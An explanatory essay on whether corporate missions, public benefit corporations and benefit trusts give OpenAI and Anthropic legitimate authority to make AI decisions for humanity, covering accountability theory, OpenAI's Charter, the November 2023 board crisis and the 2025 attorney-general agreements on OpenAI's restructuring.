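# Do corporate missions, benefit corporations and benefit trusts give AI companies authority to decide for humanity?

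## What it would mean for a company to have authority over humanity's choices

OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies that make the AI systems ChatGPT and Claude, both have legal structures that commit them to something besides profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business and can remove them. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' financial interests. A body of trustees called the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

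Humanity did not appoint Anthropic or OpenAI to decide for it, and their chief executives do not claim otherwise. In a CBS interview that aired in November 2025, Anderson Cooper asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei who had elected him and OpenAI's Sam Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*). In another interview, quoted by Fortune (2026), he described power concentrating in a few companies "almost overnight, almost by accident". Altman wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that key decisions about AI should go through democratic processes and were "not just" for AI labs to make. Both men say the decisions should not be theirs alone, yet their companies continue to make them. Does a mission, a PBC or a benefit trust give a private company any right to make such choices for everyone else, and to whom must the company answer for them?

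### The choices at stake

One choice is whether to train a more capable model, and then whether to release it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources who described employees at both companies losing confidence that anyone could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic made such a choice in November 2026, when it delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from a large amount of data) by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quoted Amodei's explanation that the company first wanted better security and better alignment (how closely a model's behavior matches what its makers intend).

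A company can take a model off the market, but it cannot recall a pathogen that somebody has made with the model's help, or count on regaining control of a system that has escaped. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that the size of such risks depends on how developers train and test their models, and on whether they are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. It matters a great deal whether developers do so by choice or because they must.

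AI companies also choose how to handle dangerous knowledge. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that they would not publish their methods. Nobody can take back a published attack, but secrecy prevents everyone else from checking how urgent the danger is. Altman thinks the US government should decide how AI companies handle such flaws, according to Euronews' *Should governments, not AI firms, decide how to handle AI risks?* (2026).

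Another such choice is how much harm people should accept. Altman has said that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, objected that nobody elected Altman to make that trade-off, and cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data-centre construction while safeguards catch up. The poll covers only one country, though, and a choice can be unpopular even when the person making it had the right to do so.

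### Power, permission, authority and accountability

In a block of twelve flats, the only valve on the water main is in a cupboard in a ground-floor flat. A visitor who opens the cupboard has the power to cut off everybody's water, but no permission or authority to do it. A top-floor tenant has legal permission to use the valve under her lease, but no power, because she has no key to the flat. The residents have elected a caretaker to decide when the water goes off for repairs. The caretaker has the authority to make that decision even when the ground-floor tenant is out and the caretaker can't reach the valve and may not break in. The previous ground-floor tenant has moved away and no longer has any say over the water, but she is still accountable for what she did with it. She may still have to explain to a residents' meeting how she flooded the flat below, and pay for the ceiling.

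An AI company has practical control over technology that affects other people. It also has wide legal permission to act. Rogelberg noted in February 2026 that the United States had no federal rules prohibiting or governing the safety of AI, though 38 states had enacted transparency and safety measures. Neither control nor legal permission gives the company legitimate authority, which is the right to make decisions that bind others or settle matters for them. Legitimacy is whatever turns power into that right.

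Philosophers disagree about what makes power legitimate. Some look to consent, others to fair procedure or good results. *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics* (Grant and Keohane 2005) sets out one old answer, which it traces to John Locke. Power becomes authority when people delegate it for a purpose, and it stays legitimate only while it serves that purpose. Wealth, privilege and superior force do not make it legitimate. On this view, a mission to benefit humanity changes what a company aims at, but even if it is sincere, it gives the company no more right to decide for humanity than it had before.

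### What accountability consists of

Accountability can mean almost any good quality in an institution, from honesty to efficiency. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens narrowed it to a relation between an actor and a "forum", which is whoever receives the account, such as a parliament, a court or a journalist. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, such as a fine, a forced resignation or a ruined reputation. Bovens required that consequences be possible, though not that they be imposed, because without that possibility the actor is only volunteering information.

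By this standard, a company that publishes a long safety report has not yet accounted to anyone, because publishing a report does not create a forum, though a forum might find the report indispensable. Asking the public's opinion before a decision also falls short, because it leaves nobody to judge the decision afterward. Amodei's television interview comes closer, because a journalist asked him awkward questions and Bovens allowed that having to explain oneself on camera can itself be a consequence. It is still a weak case, since Amodei was free to decline the interview.

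On 29 September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies and Donald Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, pointed out that it left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions. The boards can act as forums inside the companies, but no forum outside them can enforce the commitment.

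A forum also has to know whom to question, and Bovens called the difficulty of working this out the problem of many hands. According to Stokel-Walker's *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026), an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks, the chief executive or a stand-in decides whether it is safe enough to release, and the Safety and Security Committee, part of the nonprofit, can halt the release. If the release goes badly, each can blame the others. Grant and Keohane would call the committee's power a check, because it works before the event, and would keep "accountability" for what happens afterwards. Bovens used the term more loosely and counted a veto among the consequences a forum can impose. Grant and Keohane's usage has an advantage here because it leaves open who, if anyone, holds the committee itself to account.

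### Accountable to whom

Grant and Keohane distinguished two models of who is entitled to judge a power-holder. In the delegation model, the right belongs to the people who entrusted it with power. In the participation model, it belongs to the people whom the power affects. A democratic election satisfies both, because the voters who choose a government also live under its laws. At the World Bank, the two groups differ. Governments created and fund the Bank, and its chief economist Joseph Stiglitz had to resign after he badly antagonised the US government. The poor people affected by the Bank's policies have no such power over it. A Bank official who says the Bank is accountable and a campaigner who says it isn't can therefore both be correct, because they are using the word in different senses.

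Companies have the same problem, but more severely. Investors entrust money to a board and can usually vote against its members or sell their shares, but people who own no shares never entrusted the board with anything. Grant and Keohane counted multinational firms among the power-holders never authorised by any body even remotely representative of the world's population, and they warned that anyone who looks for accountability only where power has been delegated will overlook this lack of accountability. If OpenAI or Anthropic replies that its directors answer to a foundation, trustees or shareholders, that may be true and still leave out nearly everyone the company's decisions affect.

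However, the participation model is hard to apply on this scale. If everyone affected by a decision were entitled to take part in it, anyone who buys petrol could claim a seat at OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. No legal institution defines a world public, and few people think of themselves as members of one. "Humanity" cannot instruct OpenAI, dismiss its board or release it from a promise. Passing the decision to a government solves part of the problem. Altman would give the decision on cryptographic flaws to the US government. Americans elect that government, but people in Brazil or India who bank over the same internet do not.

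Grant and Keohane listed seven working mechanisms of accountability, some of which outsiders can use: hierarchy within an organisation, supervision of one organisation by another, control of funding, courts, markets, judgement by peers, and public reputation. In the late 1990s activists attacked the sportswear company Nike over sweatshop labour at its contractors. Nike had not necessarily broken any law, but the activists could still hold it to a standard because its reputation was valuable to it.

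### The legal terms

Founders create a corporation by filing a certificate of incorporation with a state, which for both OpenAI and Anthropic is Delaware. The certificate sets the company's purpose, its classes of shares and the votes attached to each. Lawyers often call this document the corporate charter, but the OpenAI Charter is a different document, a statement that OpenAI wrote and published itself. Such statements can still matter in court. Frazier (2025) noted in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* that case law in Delaware and California lets judges consider outside evidence in disputes over whether an organisation has kept to its founding articles.

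Directors sit on the board, which oversees the company and appoints its chief executive. They owe a fiduciary duty, meaning that they must act loyally and carefully for a person or purpose other than themselves. A guardian who manages a child's inheritance also owes one, and may not spend the money on a car for herself. The duty restrains someone who already holds power over another's affairs, but it does not grant that power. A stranger who declares a fiduciary duty to somebody else's child gains no say in where the child goes to school. By the same reasoning, OpenAI's statement about its duty to humanity does not give it authority over humanity's choices.

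A nonprofit has a purpose instead of owners, and nobody may take its surplus as profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its articles of incorporation, quoted in *An Open Letter* by the campaigners Not For Private Gain, rule out advancing "the private gain of any person". Frazier compared the arrangement to a contract with California and Delaware, under which OpenAI received benefits such as tax exemption and had to keep to its mission in return. The two states' attorneys general, their chief legal officers, protect the public's interest in that arrangement.

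Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance its mission, which is the public benefit stated in its certificate of incorporation, with the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. OpenAI now combines a nonprofit with a PBC. After the company restructured in October 2025, its chair wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control of the for-profit".

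In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property or powers for named people, who can sue if the trustees do it badly. A purpose trust, such as Anthropic's, serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so someone else has to enforce it. That person needs standing, the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. Someone can be right that a wrong was done and still lack standing. For example, a man who watches a builder cheat his neighbour generally cannot sue over the neighbour's contract. Likewise, a company may owe a duty meant to protect people, most of whom cannot enforce it.

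### Four questions for each case

The cases that follow involve different documents and different disputes, and the same four questions apply to all of them.

1. Who authorised the decision-maker? Founders, shareholders, state officials and voters can all authorise something, but rarely the same thing. By accepting a certificate of incorporation, Delaware allows a company to exist and do business. It does not ask the company to settle how much risk the world should run.

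2. To whom does the decision-maker owe duties? A duty under a statute or a certificate carries a different weight from a sentence in a mission statement, and a duty to consider outsiders' interests is weaker than a duty to put them first.

3. Who can challenge or remove the decision-maker? The answer on paper may differ from the answer in practice. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and used it. Four days later, Stokel-Walker recalled, he was on his way back in and most of the directors who had dismissed him were on their way out.

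4. What can outsiders see? American charities file annual tax forms that anyone can read, which is how The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders* could trace the word "safely" dropping out of OpenAI's stated mission. Beyond that, the tax-law scholar Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, companies need not make very much public. Anthropic had to publish a prospectus before it listed its shares in November 2026, and readers could learn from it that the founders would keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Whether the board must have the last word on releasing a dangerous model was harder to find. Frazier told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit rule to that effect.

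## The OpenAI Charter and the board dismissal of November 2023

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was a nonprofit research laboratory and more than four years before it released ChatGPT. The Charter, which is under 500 words long, states the mission and then makes commitments about benefits, safety, technical leadership and cooperation. The nonprofit's directors tested whether they could hold the company to that mission when they dismissed Altman in November 2023.

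### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure" that AGI benefits everyone, which is broader than a promise to build AGI. In the Charter, OpenAI said it would try to build safe AGI itself but would also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others to do so. Greg Brockman, a co-founder, said on a podcast in 2019 that the goal wasn't "to be the ones to build it". Frazier, who recalled the remark, thought that so broad a mission could cover any number of activities, investments and corporate structures. This breadth gives directors a lot of freedom and makes it hard for anyone else to prove that they have strayed from the mission.

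The Charter defines AGI by the paid work a system can do, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but couldn't do most paid work would not qualify. OpenAI named no test for AGI and no outside judge. Under OpenAI's 2023 structure, the nonprofit's board would decide when the company had achieved AGI. That decision had financial consequences because Microsoft, the largest investor, had no licence to use technology that counted as AGI.

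OpenAI promised to use "any influence we obtain over AGI's deployment" for everyone's good, and not to help anyone use AI or AGI in ways that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". Both promises concern results and don't specify who decides. A company could keep them while making every decision alone, as long as it shared the proceeds fairly. OpenAI would also judge for itself how much concentration of power was undue.

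The Charter next says that OpenAI's primary fiduciary duty is to humanity. It then says that OpenAI expects to need "substantial resources" and promises to act diligently to "minimize" conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit. Trust law is usually stricter, requiring a trustee to avoid such conflicts altogether unless the beneficiaries or the terms of the trust allow them. OpenAI thus acknowledged in 2018 that it would need other people's money and that this money might conflict with its mission.

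The Charter's boldest promise is that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. OpenAI would settle the details in case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

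This is the only passage in which OpenAI offered to give up power, but OpenAI kept control of every condition. It would decide whether a rival had the right values, whether it took safety seriously and how likely it was to succeed. Neither the rival nor anyone else could require OpenAI to stop competing or to help. Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competition authorities exist partly to prevent rivals from agreeing not to compete.

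In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Yildirim reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (2026) that Amodei wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" such cooperation, and that the companies' talk of antitrust had made many people suspicious of their motives. This cooperation falls well short of the 2018 promise, because a company can share safety work with its rivals and still race them.

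### Who wrote the Charter and what force it has

The Charter lists no author. OpenAI described it as a strategy refined over two years, with "feedback from many people internal and external to OpenAI". It did not say who these people were, how it chose them or whether any of them objected. They could advise OpenAI on its promises, but they had no mandate to accept those promises on humanity's behalf.

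The Charter has no procedure for amendment either. In April 2026 Altman published five new principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) treated them as a rewriting of the company's principles, more personal and more political in tone than the Charter. By June, OpenAI (2026) was saying in its public policy agenda that these five principles guided its work. They include neither the fiduciary duty to humanity nor the promise to stop and assist. The nearest equivalent is Altman's expectation that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before it goes further.

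Altman wrote that democratic processes should settle key decisions, whereas the Charter gave the public no part in deciding anything. He also promised openness about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but he did not mention the Charter or explain what had become of its promises. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so anyone who wants to hold OpenAI to its principles must first work out which set applies.

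OpenAI's 2015 certificate of incorporation is much stricter. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) quotes its terms, under which the corporation's property is "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose and no part of its income or assets may benefit a director or any other private person. A state attorney general can sue directors who break those terms, but donors and the people the charity means to help generally cannot.

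The Charter acquired some legal force in 2019, when OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money. Frazier quoted the subsidiary's operating agreement, its governing contract, which every investor and employee encountered. Under that agreement, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter's principles took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". An investor who complained that OpenAI had passed up a lucrative product for safety would have had a weak case. But members of the public were not party to the contract, so they generally couldn't sue to enforce it.

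OpenAI (2025) also cited the Charter's definition of AGI when it defended its restructuring plans to California's attorney general. Later that year, its new business, OpenAI Group PBC, adopted the Charter as well.

Commentators dispute whether the fiduciary duty is legally binding. Latsonas found it hard to see how a duty so broad could "constrain, discipline, or bind at all". The campaigners Not For Private Gain maintained that OpenAI's directors did owe a special fiduciary duty to the nonprofit's beneficiaries, whom they identified as the public. These positions are closer than they look, because a charity's directors must serve its purpose and an attorney general can make them do so. That duty comes from the certificate of incorporation and charity law, and would exist even if OpenAI had never written the sentence about humanity.

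The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) described the Charter as having taken on "a quasi-religious quality" inside OpenAI. The article drew on the reporting of the journalist Karen Hao, who spent three days at OpenAI's office and found a gap between what the company professed in public and how it worked in private. Twelve people who had worked there between 2018 and 2024 later told a court that the nonprofit structure had been a critical condition of their involvement, according to The Decoder. One of them, Todor Markov, doubted that Altman had been sincere about the Charter and called him "a person of low integrity" in a declaration reported by Fortune (2025). Markov had by then moved to Anthropic, a competitor, and the judge declined to accept the group's brief. The brief is still decent evidence that OpenAI's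 public commitments helped it to recruit, whatever its founders privately thought of them.

### How the mission's wording changed

The mission statement in a charity's annual tax return has some legal weight, because the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can use it to judge whether the organisation still deserves its tax exemption. In *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, Willison (2026) compared the mission statements in OpenAI's returns for 2016 to 2024.

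| Tax year | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | First version: advance digital intelligence to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return; help the world build safe AI; share plans openly |
| 2018 | Dropped the promise to share plans and capabilities openly as part of a larger community |
| 2020 | Dropped "as a whole" after "humanity" |
| 2021 | Made it OpenAI's own goal to develop and deploy safe AI, in place of helping the world to build it |
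| 2022 | Added "safely", so that the aim was AI that "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Cut everything except one sentence: to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The last change to OpenAI's mission statement removed "safely", every other reference to safety and the line about financial return. The change appeared in a tax filing that OpenAI submitted in late 2025, around the time it completed its restructuring. Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University who noticed the missing word, took the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of the safety of its products.

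That may be right, but the wording alone doesn't prove it. The remaining sentence is the mission as phrased in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so the change could have been a lawyer's tidying up. "Safely" had been in the returns for only two years, although earlier versions did mention safe AI. The subsidiary's 2019 operating agreement phrased the mission differently again, as ensuring that "safe artificial general intelligence is developed and benefits all of humanity". For years, OpenAI used several versions of its mission that differed on safety, the point that worried its critics.

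Ebrahim's other argument is stronger. He wrote that it will be hard to hold the boards of the nonprofit and the business accountable for safety if neither organization's mission mentions it. An official or a journalist who thinks OpenAI has been reckless needs a standard to measure it against, and the old tax returns contained one in OpenAI's own words. OpenAI removed that standard without needing the agreement of anyone it was meant to protect.

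### From a duty to a right to decide

In a 2017 interview that Latsonas quoted, Altman said, "The only people we want to be accountable to is humanity as a whole." This sounds humble, but it leaves the company answerable to no one in particular, because humanity as a whole has no way to hold it to account. It also makes it easy to think that a company with a duty to humanity may make humanity's decisions.

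This step confuses two legal relations that the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished in the 1910s. If one person owes a duty, another person has a claim to its performance. If one person has a power, such as an employer's power to dismiss, another person is subject to its use. Neither relation implies the other, so if OpenAI owes humanity a duty, humanity has a claim against OpenAI, but the duty does not give OpenAI power over humanity.

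A defender of OpenAI would need a further premise, which the Charter's passage on technical leadership provides. OpenAI wrote that to be effective it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. This assumes that nobody can protect people from a technology without some control over it. Even if that's true, it doesn't entitle OpenAI to take that control. A lifeguard needs a clear view of the water, which is a good reason for the council to build her a tower, but it doesn't entitle her to take over someone's beach house. Needing a power in order to do good is a reason for people to grant it, and they may have reasons to refuse.

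Emergencies are a harder case for the critic. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient without consent, because waiting would be fatal and the patient cannot answer. OpenAI might argue that humanity similarly cannot give a collective answer in time. But the doctor didn't license herself, a hospital and a court can review what she did, and her power to decide ends when the patient wakes up. Governments can also answer some of these questions on humanity's behalf, although they are slow and leave many people out. At most, the comparison would justify narrow, temporary decisions that somebody else could review.

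Fiduciary law weighs against the idea that a company may decide for humanity. Latsonas recalled *Meinhard v. Salmon*, a famous 1928 New York case about two men who had a joint venture in a leased building, which Salmon managed. When the lease was about to run out, the landlord offered Salmon a bigger and better deal, and he took it without telling Meinhard. The court held that Salmon had breached his duty to disclose the opportunity and give his partner the chance to share in it. If a company owed humanity the same duty, its first obligation when it faced a momentous choice would be to tell people while they could still affect the outcome.

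### Five days in November

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had full formal control. It governed the for-profit subsidiary and could appoint or dismiss the chief executive and its own members. Because a nonprofit has no shareholders, nobody above the directors could overrule them. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI in exchange for a capped share of future profits, but Ebrahim noted that it had no seat on the board.

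Three of the board's six members worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, the chairman; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Hao told Tech Policy Press that the company had always had drama, but that it mattered far more once ChatGPT made OpenAI famous.

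On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chairman. The board announced that a review had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications" with the board, which "no longer has confidence" in his leadership, O'Brien (2023) reported for the Associated Press. The directors gave no example. Brockman resigned as president the same day.

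The directors had not prepared for the opposition to Altman's dismissal. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, publicly backed Altman, and according to Good Morning America, Microsoft announced that it had hired him and Brockman to lead a new AI department. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier, also signed the letter and said he regretted his part.

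Neither Microsoft nor the employees could outvote the board, but they could put pressure on it because OpenAI depended on its staff's knowledge and on Microsoft's computers and money, and Microsoft was offering to hire the staff. The directors could have kept their seats, but they would have governed a company with almost no employees. On 21 November they agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, joined as chairman, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined as a director. When OpenAI announced the new board, it gave Microsoft a non-voting observer and promised a review of what had happened.

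According to the employees' letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees cited this as proof that the board was unfit, but it is a fair reading of the Charter, under which the mission could succeed through other people's work. If the duty is to humanity, OpenAI's survival matters only as far as it helps humanity. Many employees had joined because of that mission, and most of them also held a financial stake in the company. The letter doesn't show which mattered more to them, and the answer probably varied from person to person.

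### What the review found and what the directors said

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and, according to Fortune (2024), examined 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust between Altman and the board, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning key stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. The Daily Journal reported that Taylor told reporters the review had also concluded that the old board acted in good faith.

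OpenAI did not release the full report, so outsiders have to take the summary on trust. That matters because the dispute was about whether people at OpenAI were telling each other the truth. The firm worked for a board formed as part of the agreement to bring Altman back, and the committee that received the findings recommended that the board endorse his rehiring. This doesn't make the findings false, and some of them are awkward for Altman's side, especially the one about the board's discretion to fire him.

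The former directors have since given some of the examples they withheld in 2023. In May 2024, Toner said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She said that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. That same month, she and McCauley argued in *The Economist* that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit.

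Sutskever testified in October 2025 in a deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. At the outside directors' request, he had written a 52-page memo that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. Much of the material had come from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. He thought the board had rushed the process, which he attributed to inexperience.

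These accounts are more consistent with the review than either side's supporters tend to admit. Stokel-Walker summarised the review as finding that a breakdown in trust prompted the decision, "rather than concerns about AI safety". But if Toner is right, safety was one of the subjects on which the directors could no longer rely on what Altman told them. A part-time board sees very little of a laboratory directly and depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. If the directors stop believing him, they lose their means of protecting the mission, even if no particular product has alarmed them.

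### Failed guardians or bad judges

On one reading, the mission board failed in the situation OpenAI had designed it for. The directors had legal control and acted within their discretion when they dismissed the chief executive, but investors and staff who strongly disliked the decision, and could withdraw their money and skills, reversed it in less than a week. Neither the operating agreement, which put the mission above profit, nor Microsoft's acceptance of a structure in which it had no vote prevented the reversal. Designers of similar boards can learn from this that a right to dismiss the chief executive is worth little if the staff and the computing power can leave with him.

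The other reading is that the directors acted badly and others rightly stopped them. They removed the head of a major company at short notice and gave one sentence of explanation. Under Bovens's test of accountability, a forum should hear the actor's explanation before it passes judgement, and Altman had no chance to give one. The dismissal might also have harmed the mission, because if the staff had gone to Microsoft, the work would have continued inside an ordinary shareholder-owned company with no Charter and no nonprofit above it.

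Both readings are partly right. The case against the directors' procedure is strong, since WilmerHale and Sutskever, who had little else in common, both thought the board had hurried. But a bad procedure doesn't show that the people who reversed the decision were entitled to do so. Nadella and the employees were no more impartial than the board, and they didn't examine the evidence against Altman before demanding his return. If the directors had published their examples on the Friday, the staff might have backed them, or might have judged the complaints too thin to justify a dismissal. Either way, people would have argued about Altman's conduct as well as about who could leave.

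On the first reading, four directors chosen by earlier directors were defending humanity's interests as they saw them. On the second, a large investor and several hundred employees corrected the directors' mistake. On either reading, the people who used ChatGPT, and the far larger number who would live with whatever OpenAI built next, had no vote in the dismissal or the return. In its announcement, OpenAI said it wanted users and "community members" to be able to trust the company, but it gave them no board seat or observer. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had the legal power to question how the charity's directors were behaving, but they took no public part in those five days. They became involved when OpenAI tried to change its structure.

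## What two attorneys general required of OpenAI in 2025, and how it has worked

State attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity exists to help are usually too numerous or too scattered to act together. If the manager of a home for stray dogs sells the building to her brother for less than it is worth, the dogs cannot sue, and the donors may no longer be alive to object. English law made the Crown's attorney general responsible for protecting charities, and American states later gave their own attorneys general the same job.

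Two attorneys general supervise OpenAI's nonprofit. It is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Here, those beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The nonprofit also operates and holds assets in California, whose attorney general supervises charities that do so, even those incorporated elsewhere.

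This made Kathy Jennings, the elected attorney general of Delaware, a state with about a million people, humanity's legal representative in a dispute over AGI. She worked with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. But both answer to their own states' voters, so most of the people they were protecting gained representatives they did not choose and cannot dismiss.

The agreement that Bonta's office eventually signed, the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), shows the difference. Bonta entered into it on behalf of the people of California. Its preamble mentions jobs, office space and tax revenue, and OpenAI's first commitment is to keep its headquarters in the state. A Californian official can reasonably want that, but the location of OpenAI's headquarters matters little to the rest of humanity.

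### The plans of December 2024 and May 2025

Jennings opened her review in October 2024, after news broke that OpenAI wanted to become a PBC. OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit subsidiary would become a PBC and run the whole business. The nonprofit would receive shares in the PBC, which would make it very rich but give it no more say over AI than any other minority shareholder. It would hire staff for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

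In April 2025 Not For Private Gain (2025), whose signatories included lawyers, AI researchers and former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general to stop the plan. They named six safeguards that it put at risk:

- the rule that the mission outranks profit
- a duty to the mission that the attorneys general can enforce
- a cap on investors' profits
- a board with a majority of independent directors
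- the nonprofit's ownership of any AGI that OpenAI builds
- the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival and assist it

Altman had described the first five to Congress in May 2023 as features that kept OpenAI focused on its mission. The signatories asked why these features had become obstacles to the mission by 2024. They also argued that no sum of money could serve the nonprofit's purpose as well as control of a leading AI company.

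On 5 May OpenAI dropped the idea of separating the nonprofit from the business and announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The Delaware announcement credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta for the change. Ten days later, OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action to Protect the Charitable Nature* (2025) cited this continuing control in answer to a separate complaint from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. The company told Bonta that the complaint rested on "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable purpose.

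OpenAI still meant to abolish the profit cap and wanted an ordinary structure in which everyone held stock. It said a cap had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies" (quoted in a second letter by Not For Private Gain, 2025).

The second letter also objected to the word "control". Shareholders normally elect directors and vote on a few fundamental changes, while the directors run the company. By default, a PBC's directors must balance mission and profit, whoever elected them. If a director chose profit over safety, the nonprofit might be able to dismiss him, but the same law would bind his replacement, who might have to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose power. They supervise the nonprofit's directors, so they can make them use their existing powers but cannot give them new ones.

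The signatories therefore wanted the company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission above every other interest, and they wanted the nonprofit to be able to dismiss the company's directors and executives. In October the nonprofit got that power over directors, and the company was required to put the mission first in one class of decisions.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI and California signed their agreement on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced a "Statement of No Objection" the next day. Jennings had spent a year on the review and hired an outside law firm and an investment bank for it. Both officials promised not to oppose the restructuring, though Bonta's promise depended on the accuracy of what OpenAI had told him. These promises allowed OpenAI to reorganise itself but gave it no authority to decide for humanity.

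The table follows the comparison in Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

| | Before | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission outrank profit? | Always | No | On safety and security only |
| Nonprofit's control | Manages the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and can remove them; its committee can halt releases |
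| AGI, once built | The nonprofit governs it | No special right | No special right |
| Nonprofit's money | About 2% of the equity, plus all profit above the cap | A stake reportedly worth $30 billion | 26% of the equity, worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more shares later |
| The Charter | Binding on the business by contract | Not mentioned | The company publishes it as its guiding principles |

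Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint the company's directors. Both the Foundation and the shareholders can remove them, but shareholders need a two-thirds vote and cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's mission, any sale of its main assets and the creation of most new shares that could vote on directors.

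These powers come with a special class of shares, which the Foundation's board may give up. The board would have to notify Bonta 21 days before agreeing to a change of control, and he could hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the deal. The agreement gives him no veto, so he would have to use his general powers over charities to stop the deal. OpenAI expects to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain (2026) asked it to confirm that the Foundation would keep its powers after the sale.

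The most important new rule, in the company's certificate of incorporation, requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with "safety and security issues". On other matters they may weigh profit against the mission, as PBC directors ordinarily do. The rule's effect therefore depends heavily on which decisions concern safety. It clearly covers the release of a model that could help someone make a weapon, and clearly not the price of a subscription. The agreement has no definition that would settle harder cases, such as a military contract or a campaign against a safety bill.

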